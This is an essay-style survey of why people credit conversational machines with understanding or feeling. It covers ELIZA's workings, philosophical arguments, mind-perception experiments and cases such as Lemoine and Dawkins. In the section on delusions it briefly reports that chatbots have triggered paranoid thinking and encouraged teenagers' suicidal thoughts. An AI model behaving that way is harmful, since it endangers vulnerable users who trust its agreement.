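# Why people over-attribute understanding to conversational machines

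## What it means to credit a machine with too much understanding

People who talk with a machine often credit it with more understanding, feeling or intention than it has. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot, or program that converses in ordinary language. ELIZA turned its users' sentences back into questions, and some users became convinced that it understood them. The term *ELIZA effect* now means reading far more understanding into a program's words than its workings warrant. Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text, and they can do a great deal that ELIZA could not.

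One version of ELIZA had about 200 lines of code. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) points out that anyone who reads them can see keyword tricks and no understanding. Nobody can read a language model's billions of parameters in the same way, so people fall back on intuition, and Bonard sees two threats to it. One is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. The other is chauvinism, an arbitrary refusal to grant a machine what one would grant a person on the same evidence.

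An attribution is a judgement that something has a mental capacity, whether the person states the judgement or only acts on it. People over-attribute when they judge that a system has a capacity it lacks, or more of a capacity than it has, and under-attribute when they judge that it lacks a capacity it has.

### Competence, comprehension and experience

A chatbot that answers questions about anxiety disorders well has competence, the ability to do a task to some standard. A user may also credit it with comprehension, supposing that it grasps what anxiety is, how fear and avoidance reinforce each other, and what would follow if a patient stopped avoiding things. A user may even credit it with conscious experience, supposing that it has felt anxious or could.

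Among people, talking sensibly about a feeling, understanding it and having felt it nearly always go together. Someone who talks sensibly about anxiety knows what the word means and has been anxious. People are so used to inferring one from another that few notice doing it, but the inference has no such support when the speaker is a machine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that competence in a system does not by itself imply experience, welfare or a claim to moral concern.

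Most experts think current AI systems have no subjective experience. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the day were conscious, while 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. These surveys can't settle the question, because the philosophers answered before modern chatbots reached the public and no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Still, a user who feels sure that a chatbot suffers goes well beyond what most specialists believe.

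### What would count as understanding?

Calling an attribution excessive presupposes some idea of how much the system really has. For comprehension, researchers have never agreed on the yardstick.

The philosopher John Searle set the strictest standard for understanding in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. People outside take his symbols for answers to questions about a story, and find them as good as a native speaker's, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either. He meant that it has no understanding at all, like an adding machine, rather than a partial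 understanding like his own of German.

The best-known reply concedes that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Defenders can insist that the man's head might contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd. He objected that the only evidence for it was the good answers, and whether those are evidence of understanding was the point in dispute. If Searle is right, anyone who credits a machine with literal understanding just because it runs a program is over-attributing, however well the machine performs.

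Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained on text alone has too little information to learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e, but such a system meets only the expressions. In their illustration, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with stock praise, which she accepts because she supplies all the meaning herself. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give her useful advice.

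Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got "You're not going to get away with this!" Nobody would expect that reply from a chatbot in 2026, so the argument now depends on its principle rather than on this example. The main question is how much about the world can be recovered from text. Freire and colleagues describe a model that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, yet formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed. This result doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because a board position is not a communicative intent, but it does show that strings of symbols can carry more information about their subject than one might guess. Many current systems also learn from images and human feedback, so the argument, strictly stated, doesn't cover them.

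Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, reported a survey that asked researchers in the field whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there is more than one kind of understanding. Human understanding uses compact causal models and needs little data. A language model uses statistical correlations on a scale no person could manage, and this might be a nonhuman form of understanding with its own strengths. On this view, a user can be right that a chatbot understands but wrong to expect human understanding, with its pattern of strengths and failures. Searle accepted in 1980 that understanding has kinds and degrees, but he thought this was beside the point because in some cases there is plainly no understanding.

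In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask anyone who says that a machine understands to specify the system, what it understands, and which account of understanding they are using. They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding means performing well on that test, but EQUATION does if it means having the right internal structure, because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. On times missing from the table, EQUATION would perform better too. Some accounts also require felt experience or a certain history, such as real contact with the thing understood. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and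 still disagree about whether its user credits it with too much understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that we can't, in practice, replace the idea of understanding with talk of statistics alone. A doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from an AI model has to know whether the model tracked the causes of the disease or matched surface features of the case. In drawing that distinction, she is asking whether the model understands, even if she doesn't use the word. They add that studies of models' inner workings complicate the question, because a language model runs many mechanisms of uneven quality in parallel. A good answer may rest on shallow mechanisms, and a model may give a bad answer even though one of its mechanisms is sound, because the others override it.

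### The four cases

For any single capacity, there are four possibilities:

| | The person credits it | The person denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system has it** | Correct attribution | Under-attribution |
| **The system lacks it** | Over-attribution | Correct denial |

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. A person can make both at once about the same chatbot, for instance by believing that it is fond of them but can't really do arithmetic.

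An experiment that measures only what people believe about a machine can't show whether they are right. This hardly mattered with ELIZA, because its code settled the question, but it matters now. Suppose a language model solves an open mathematical problem with a proof that passes Lean, a program that checks each step by fixed logical rules. ELIZA's users supplied most of the sense they found in its replies, but a faulty proof would fail Lean's check however generously people read it. It would be false to call this competence an illusion. Whether the model comprehended the mathematics would depend on the disputes above, and the proof would be no evidence that it felt anything.

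### The habit of denying

Under-attribution also has a history. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine has managed it. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think*, and a well-known quip defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and understood nothing.

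The critics were not obviously wrong. They could reasonably have believed that championship chess required something like general insight, then learned from Deep Blue that chess could be won by fast search. Such a change of view becomes suspect when critics never say in advance what would count as intelligence, and decide after every success that the task didn't require it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make a related criticism of researchers, who they say judge machines by human standards without justifying those standards. Psychologists have long separated competence from performance, because a student can pass an exam by cheating or fail it from nerves. They observe that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, doubting that successes show competence but accepting failures as evidence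 that it is missing.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In one study, researchers asked models directly whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to such sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. In another case, people seemed to parse nested clauses better than models, but only the people had received instructions and practice. Given a few examples, the models did as well or better.

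The danger is that a defender can excuse any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as irrelevant only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. The second condition can be hard to apply. When models did worse at letter analogies in a scrambled alphabet, some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the task required counting positions, which models do badly without tools. We have to decide what analogy is before we can judge whether keeping track of positions is part of it or a distraction from it.

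Millière and Rathkopf name a further error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is dismissing a machine's method because it differs from the human one. A program must learn a general procedure, not just memorise a table of sums, to add in any interesting sense, but the procedure doesn't have to be one that people use.

### What people see when they see a mind

Ordinary people may not use the same categories as philosophers. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports results from 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, a man in a vegetative state, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would rather save. Respondents compared two characters at a time, marking on a five-point scale which had more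 of the capacity.

A factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, found two. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, and hunger loaded on it at .97 and fear at .93. *Agency* is the capacity to think and act, and self-control loaded on it at .97, morality at .93 and memory at .91. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) reports that people grant robots agency more readily than experience.

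The well-known division between agency and experience is not entirely clean. Thought loaded on both (.73 on agency and .68 on experience), as did consciousness (.69 and .71). The analysis also correlated 18 capacities across only 13 characters, so the result may depend heavily on which characters were included. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature. According to their summary, reprinted on MindBlog (2017), their four studies found three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind, and each mixed elements of agency and experience. Having three clusters is useful for chatbots because a person might readily grant a chatbot memory and reasoning (mind), readily deny it hunger (body), and hesitate over pride or guilt (heart). A single "experience" score would average the last two together.

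Neither scheme distinguishes competence from understanding. A respondent who gives a chatbot a high agency score may think that it understands its plans, or only that it produces good ones.

### Four ways to measure attribution

The most direct method is to ask people in a questionnaire how far a system can think, plan or feel pain, but this misses judgements that they make without noticing. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2019 study by the communication researcher Jaime Banks in which 469 participants each considered one of four agents named Ray, three of them machines and one human. Participants explained the behaviour of the humanlike machines in terms of beliefs and intentions, but this did not correlate with whether they said that Ray had a mind. The direct question may have missed attributions that participants really made, or they may have used mental language only because it was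 convenient, as when people say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature. Wording can also prompt people to attribute a mind. Gray and colleagues described the robot Kismet as perceiving social signals and delivering "his own signals" in return.

In a forced-choice test, a judge must pick between options, typically whether the author of a conversation is a person or a machine. The results are easy to count, but they don't show how sure the judge was unless the researchers ask. The test also measures a belief about the author's identity, so a judge may decide that a text is human because of a typing error, without having any view on whether its author understood anything.

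Other researchers observe behaviour, such as whether people are polite to a machine or help it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a laboratory study in which 48 people watched a film in a room with a robot, which brought them food and then asked for help tidying up. Those who saw the robot as acting of its own accord helped it 50% more quickly. But most participants helped anyway, and people may help out of habit or to please the experimenter.

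Reliance on advice, meaning whether a person changes an answer because a chatbot recommended another, is the measure closest to practical harm. But people rely on calculators without seeing a mind in them, and a doctor may overrule a program she thinks brilliant because the responsibility is hers. Reliance mostly depends on how competent people expect the machine to be, and researchers can learn almost nothing from it about whether people think the machine has feelings. Its advantage is that researchers can check whether the advice is right, so they can count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, without first settling what understanding is.

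## Case reports from ELIZA's users to Richard Dawkins

Long before psychologists wrote questionnaires about machine minds, the evidence that people over-attribute understanding came from stories about particular users. The oldest concern ELIZA, and judging them requires knowing what the program did with a sentence.

### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA's users sat at a typewriter connected to a large shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When they typed a sentence and pressed return twice, the typewriter printed a reply in capital letters. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program to dispel its magic. He hoped readers would think "I could have written that".

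The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. When it found more than one keyword, it kept the one with the highest rank. It cut the input at commas and full stops, so it only worked on a single phrase or sentence. Each keyword had decomposition rules, which were templates for splitting a sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule had reassembly rules for building a reply from those parts.

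Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me." ELIZA finds the keyword "you" and tries this decomposition rule:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

A 0 matches any number of words, so the rule splits the sentence into (1) "It seems that", (2) "you", (3) "hate" and (4) "me". A reassembly rule for that template is:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. It does this without using the meaning of "hate". If the user had typed "It seems that you blorp me", ELIZA would have printed WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I BLORP YOU. If the user had stopped at "It seems that you hate", the template would not have matched, because it requires a "me". ELIZA would then have tried other rules for the same keyword, ending with (0 YOU 0), which matches any sentence containing "you".

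When ELIZA found no keyword, it could print a stock remark, such as "please go on" or "I see" (Smithsonian magazine, *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*), or bring back something it had made from an earlier input. In the dialogue that Weizenbaum printed, a woman complains about her boyfriend and then about her father. Near the end she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there, which looks like a shrewd connection. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every other reply in the dialogue responded only to the line just before it. Readers supplied any continuity they saw in those other replies.

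Rules like these contain no facts about the world, and in most conversations that would soon show. Weizenbaum therefore looked for a kind of conversation in which one party's ignorance would go unnoticed. He chose psychotherapy in the style of Carl Rogers, where the therapist mostly reflects the client's words back. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum told a newspaper in 1984 that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender instead.

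Users who assume the therapist has a purpose can excuse the program's mistakes. They can find a reason behind an odd reply and may think the therapist cleverer for it. But Weizenbaum thought their whole image of the partner could collapse if the excuses they had to invent became too large or contradicted each other.

Weizenbaum was interested in such effects before he built ELIZA. His short 1962 article "How to make a computer appear intelligent" described a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, and he was drawn to the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" that the program gave. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret each other in conversation, and never set out to invent a chatbot.

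### The secretary and the "young lady"

Weizenbaum's 1967 paper contains an anecdote that writers on chatbots have repeated ever since. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked one day to try it. He wrote that she of course knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program kept up its illusion.

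Weizenbaum told the story again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and Berry and Ciston (2024) compare the two versions. The events hardly differ, but he drew a much darker lesson from them in 1976. He now used the secretary as an example of how deeply people got emotionally involved with the program and "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". He wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

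The secretary's request for privacy is weak evidence that she thought ELIZA understood her. Neither account records what she typed or what she thought the program was doing with it. She may have felt understood, but she may also have disliked having her employer read over her shoulder while she typed something personal. People want privacy when they write in a diary, too, without supposing that the diary understands them. Retellings have also added to the story. Pruijt (2006), in *Social Interaction with Computers*, says Weizenbaum watched her confide sensitive personal problems to the program, which goes beyond what either version of the anecdote reports.

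Many later writers have also assumed that the secretary was the woman in the printed dialogue, whom Weizenbaum called a "young lady" in 1976. Berry and Ciston found no record that confirms or refutes this. One person who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told the researchers that they were the same woman, but Weizenbaum never linked the two in his books and papers. For a while the research group wondered whether either woman had existed, or both were composites or a running joke at MIT. In August 2024 they reported that they were nearly certain of the secretary's name and were debating how to acknowledge her.

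The dialogue was edited. In a version from March 1965 in the MIT archives, the woman responds to ELIZA's sympathy with "He's right. I am unhappy", and then hopes to get along better with her father. In the version published in 1966, she says "It's true. I am unhappy", adds that she needs some help, and hopes to get along with her mother, whom the archive version never mentions. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. The printed dialogue is still fair evidence of the kind of reply ELIZA could produce, but not of what any one user believed, because more than one person may have typed the user's lines.

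### Delusion, pretence and play

Even the well-attested reactions to ELIZA can be interpreted in several ways. By 1976, Weizenbaum saw them as delusion. He had more evidence than one secretary's reaction. In the 1966 paper, he had written that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In a 1972 interview, he recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, as "instant converts" who pressed him to develop the program for treatment.

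These reactions were of different kinds. Someone who thinks a person is typing the replies is mistaken about who is there, but given that belief, it is sensible to assume that the other party understands. The secretary did not make this mistake. The psychiatrists may not have thought ELIZA understood anything, since a treatment can help a patient without understanding them. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, defended computer psychotherapy on this ground, writing that it would be moral if it cured people.

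The sociologist Sherry Turkle offered a gentler reading, in which people know throughout what ELIZA is but can suspend disbelief for a while, as they do in a theatre. They then help to protect the illusion, for instance by typing only what the program can handle. Turkle still did not think the effect was trivial. In a passage that Berry and Ciston quote, she wrote that very small amounts of interactivity lead us to "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object".

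Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a scholar of digital media, has read the conversations as play, and Weizenbaum's 1967 paper strongly supports this reading. Weizenbaum reported there that he told first-time users to imagine a problem of the sort one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to a real one, and under no circumstances step out of the role. If they did, the replies quickly got worse. So a transcript in which somebody addresses ELIZA as a doctor may show only a cooperative person following instructions. The instructions don't obviously explain why the secretary wanted Weizenbaum out of the room, though people can also be shy about pretending.

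Users also wish to be heard. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the therapist's role helped users maintain a "sense of being heard and understood". A user might enjoy that sense and come back for it without ever deciding whether it was accurate. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam told Smithsonian magazine that her father would recognise "the tragedy of people attaching to literally zeros and ones".

These readings imply different behaviour. Somebody who was playing would drop the pretence as soon as a friend asked a serious question about it, while somebody with a delusion would defend the belief and act on it after leaving the typewriter. Nobody seems to have checked at the time. Pruijt reviewed the proposed explanations, including technical naivety and a taste for anthropomorphism, and described the literature on ELIZA's effect on its users as anecdotal. He singled out a popular story in which a man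 mistakes ELIZA for a colleague on a chat link and becomes furious at its replies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told it as a possible myth, while the design writer Donald Norman told it as fact.

### Blake Lemoine and Richard Dawkins

The modern cases are better documented because the people involved explained themselves in public. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. According to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), he believed that it had interests and that people should use it only with its consent. Google later fired him. Lemoine can't have thought a person was typing the answers, and technical naivety is unlikely to explain his belief, since he was an engineer at the company that built the model.

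The biologist Richard Dawkins is a still more surprising case, since he made much of his reputation as a sceptic. In February 2025 he discussed consciousness with ChatGPT. His friend and fellow biologist Jerry Coyne reprinted part of the exchange in *Richard Dawkins chats with AI about consciousness* (2025), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. At that point Dawkins accepted the chatbot's statement that it was not conscious, but he added that he saw no reason why a future program should not be.

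Fifteen months later, Dawkins thought that the future program might have arrived. *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026), the first of his two essays for the website UnHerd, started from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. Dawkins took the game as a test of consciousness, and proposed that the longer and more searching the interrogation, the surer one should be that a machine that passes is conscious. Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote him a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a task that Turing had imagined a machine dodging, then others in the styles of Burns, Keats and the famously bad poet William McGonagall. If such machines were not conscious, Dawkins asked, what more could it take to convince anybody that they were?

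Dawkins then asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. It answered that it didn't know whether it had an inner life, but that the conversation had felt engaging. He named his instance "Claudia" and gave it the manuscript of a novel he was writing. Its response to the novel struck him as so subtle and sensitive that he typed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

Dawkins's account of his own behaviour is more useful as evidence than his conclusion. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* quotes him as writing that he totally forgot he was talking to machines. He worried about trying their patience, and would have been almost as embarrassed to confess something shameful to Claudia as to a human friend. When he suspected that Claudia was not conscious, he kept quiet for fear of hurting her feelings. People have always guessed something similar about Weizenbaum's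 secretary, but Dawkins reported it himself. His silence also shows that social behaviour can continue even when a person doubts that the machine is conscious.

Most of the replies were hostile. In *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Dawkins had looked only at Claude's outputs and never asked how they came about. A language model can write about how its children are doing without having any, or say it finds a conversation engaging without being engaged, because people write such sentences. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, similarly argued that a model trained on people's extensive writing about consciousness will produce moving passages on the subject whether or not it feels anything. Both men accused Dawkins of the "argument from personal incredulity", a fallacy he had mocked in creationists who could not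 imagine how evolution produced an eye or a wing.

Seth also compared chatbots with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Both consist of algorithms running on silicon and trained on huge amounts of data, yet hardly anybody wonders whether AlphaFold is conscious. Seth concluded that the difference in our reactions probably comes from our own psychology, which is especially susceptible to language. A defender of Dawkins could answer that conversation is better evidence of a mind than protein structures are. That is true among humans, but whether it is true of chatbots depends on Marcus's question about where the sentences come from.

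What a chatbot says about its inner life, including any denial, is weaker evidence because developers choose the character it plays. In the ScienceAlert article, Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss explain that a raw language model merely continues a text. Given a question, it may continue as if from a crime novel and describe the speaker's murder. Developers then steer the model into the role of a helpful assistant, though they could equally have it play a squirrel. Dawkins accepted ChatGPT's denial in 2025 and overruled Claude's professed uncertainty in 2026, but neither statement was much evidence either way.

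It is also hard to see which answer would have counted against consciousness in Dawkins's test. He took Claude's verses, its talk about itself and, in the end, its admission that it didn't know as evidence for it. Defector's *The Claude Delusion* doubted that chats lasting "nearly two days" met his own demand for a prolonged interrogation. Dawkins undercut his own inference by suggesting, in a speculation about evolution, that there may be two ways of being competent, one conscious and one not. If so, we can't tell from Claude's competence which way it uses.

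Haggstrom partly defended Dawkins in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*. He conceded that Turing's test concerned thinking and that Dawkins had confused this with consciousness, but noted that nobody can observe consciousness in other people either. Turing himself had remarked that we get round this by a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and Dawkins was extending the convention to Claude. Haggstrom answered the usual objection, that other people have brains like ours and Claude doesn't, by arguing that each of us has only one certain example of a conscious being to generalise from, and that philosophers have not established which of its features matter. He thought Dawkins was suitably humble and Marcus was far too certain that Claude feels nothing.

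Haggstrom is right that the critics cannot prove their case, but an open question calls for humility and doesn't justify telling a chatbot that it "bloody well" is conscious. Dawkins's main mistake was to infer experience from comprehension. He may have been quite right that Claude's response to his novel was subtle and that it grasped what the book was about. Marcus reprinted a 2022 passage comparing language models to Scrabble players who use the words of a foreign language without knowing what they mean, and declared that every word of it applied to Claude. That is a poor description of a system that can discuss an unpublished novel to its author's satisfaction, whatever the system feels.

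By November 2026 Dawkins had retreated. When Hoskin, in *Dawkins's leap of faith*, asked whether he still believed that Claude was conscious, he said "I don't know" and that he had "perhaps foolishly stuck my neck out". But he still challenged his critics, many of whom accept that some future machine might be conscious, to say what such a machine could do to convince them beyond what Claude already does.

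### Users who developed delusions

Weizenbaum used "delusional" loosely, for ordinary people who got too involved with a program. Some recent cases fit the clinical sense, in which a person firmly holds a false belief despite the evidence. Smithsonian magazine notes that reports of chatbots triggering paranoid or delusional thinking are increasingly common, and that some of those affected had no history of mental illness. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have said that chatbots encouraged their children's suicidal thoughts.

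The false belief in such a case may be about something other than the chatbot, such as a conspiracy or a great discovery the user thinks they have made. Over-attribution can still do harm, because a user who thinks the chatbot has understood and weighed the idea will take its agreement as a second opinion.

Researchers have also studied the chat logs of users who developed delusions. A log is much better evidence than an anecdote about ELIZA because it preserves both sides of the conversation and can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea. But it can't show how the user was sleeping or whether an illness had already begun. And if researchers collect logs only from people who came to harm, they can't tell how many others had similar conversations without being harmed.

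The psychiatrist Jodi Halpern has warned that people can develop "powerful attachments" to chatbots, and some users have fallen in love with theirs. But psychologists usually reserve "attachment" for a bond in which a person turns to a particular individual for comfort and is distressed by separation. A user can be fond of a chatbot, or use it heavily, without being attached in this sense or thinking that it returns the feeling.

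Case reports are good evidence that something can happen. Lemoine and Dawkins both knew that they were talking to a language model, but both still credited it with a mind because of how it conversed. Nobody can estimate from such cases how often this happens, because they became famous for being striking, and Weizenbaum never reported how many people tried ELIZA without attributing understanding to it. Haggstrom's estimate that thousands or "probably millions" of users are having experiences like Dawkins's is a guess. The causes are just as hard to identify. Dawkins was talking to a capable model with a friendly persona, about subjects he loved and a novel he had written, and any of these might have been the reason.

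## Theories of why people see a mind behind words

Lemoine and Dawkins knew they were talking to a machine, so mistaking it for a person can't explain their reactions. Psychologists, philosophers and sociologists have proposed other causes, including quick perception, the user's own needs, the usefulness of explaining behaviour by beliefs, the link between language and thought, and the way conversation works. Several of these could affect the same person, but they lead to different predictions about who will see a mind in a machine and what would make the impression fade.

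### Quick perception of agency

The classic evidence that people readily see agents comes from a film with no conversation. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle opens and closes like a door. The large triangle hits the small triangle until the small one stands motionless against a wall, chases the disc around inside the rectangle, and breaks the walls after the other two have left.

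The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 of them told a connected story.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so their answers can't show that people do this unprompted. But their interpretations closely followed the movements. Thirty-five women described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar, and 33 thought the disc had gone into the "house" for protection or out of fear. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and answered questions that again presupposed persons. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

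None of these women need have believed that cardboard could feel rage. But the film shows how little it takes to make people describe things in terms of motives, and many researchers think the tendency has an evolutionary origin. The psychologist Justin Barrett proposed what he called a hyperactive agency detection device. Freire and colleagues summarise his reasoning: mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator costs much less than missing a predator in the bush. Suppose that p is the probability of a predator, M is the cost of missing it and F is the cost of a false alarm. Running away is the better choice whenever

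pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

If missing a predator is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, an animal should run whenever the probability of a predator is above about 1%. It can therefore have a good reason to run without having a reason to believe a predator is there. Similarly, a person can jump at a rustle while thinking it was probably the wind. To explain over-attribution, the theory needs the further assumption that evolution built the bias into perception itself, so that people experience an agent rather than merely take precautions.

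In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke applies the idea to language. Babies who can't yet talk treat communication as a sign of agency, often a stronger one than physical resemblance to familiar agents. A chatbot may therefore trigger the same response as the rustle in the grass. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

If these theories are right, the impression of a mind should arise quickly, depend on cues such as well-timed replies, and persist even when people know a machine produced those cues, much as an optical illusion persists after someone measures it. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday matters such as food. All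 of them knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human, but almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

The same data fit poorly with the idea of a universal reflex. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that gap may come from how people in different countries use rating scales. Quick perception also does not easily explain why Dawkins defended his first impression in print after he had plenty of time to correct it.

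### Knowledge, prediction and company

People see minds in some things and not others, and the same person may see a mind in something one day and not the next. *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposed three factors to explain this variation.

People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so when they meet something unfamiliar they reason from themselves. They do so more readily if the thing resembles a person, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists voice and gestures among the features that have this effect in robots. Two motives also make people more or less inclined to reason this way. One, which psychologists call effectance motivation, is the wish to understand, predict and control what is around them. The other is the wish for company.

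Heider had already noticed that motives help a viewer make sense of the film. He later wrote that it was "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when seen as mere movement, but became a unified structure once the shapes had motives. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested whether things that are hard to predict seem more human. In two samples, of 49 and 63 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (r = .52) or its own beliefs and desires (r = .34). People with faulty computers may differ in other ways, so the next study held the objects constant.

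Waytz and colleagues asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets, including Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that it would do one or the other, but that they couldn't choose which. On a seven-point scale of mental traits, gadgets averaged 2.02 when described as unpredictable and 1.69 when described as predictable. The difference was reliable, but both averages are close to "not at all". A further experiment found that anthropomorphising something made it seem more predictable and understandable, which is consistent with the idea that people anthropomorphise to make sense of things.

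The implications for chatbots are less clear. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding by Göbel and colleagues that familiar and frequent users of chatbots see them as more humanlike. It also attributes this to effectance, on the grounds that users learn to predict the chatbot over time. Perhaps an unpredictable thing invites people to imagine a mind, and the imagined mind then makes it feel familiar. But if both surprise and familiarity can raise anthropomorphism, a chatbot experiment can't count against the theory until researchers work out when each effect should be stronger.

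### Does loneliness make machines seem human?

Researchers have tested the wish for company more than any other explanation, usually by measuring loneliness. Epley and colleagues reported in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) that chronically lonely people attributed more human traits to gadgets. When the researchers made people feel lonely, those people described their pets as more human and believed more strongly in supernatural agents such as God. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci again found a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism in a study of 178 people, *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016). Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship reduced their anthropomorphism.

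Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, ran a much larger test with 885 Americans and found weak or no support for the original link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. Reviewers had approved the plan before anyone collected data, which makes selective reporting much harder. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, called the outcome a non-replication and noted that earlier follow-ups had been mixed. There was more support for the idea that people anthropomorphise because they want to predict how things will behave, since they anthropomorphised gadgets more when they thought them less controllable.

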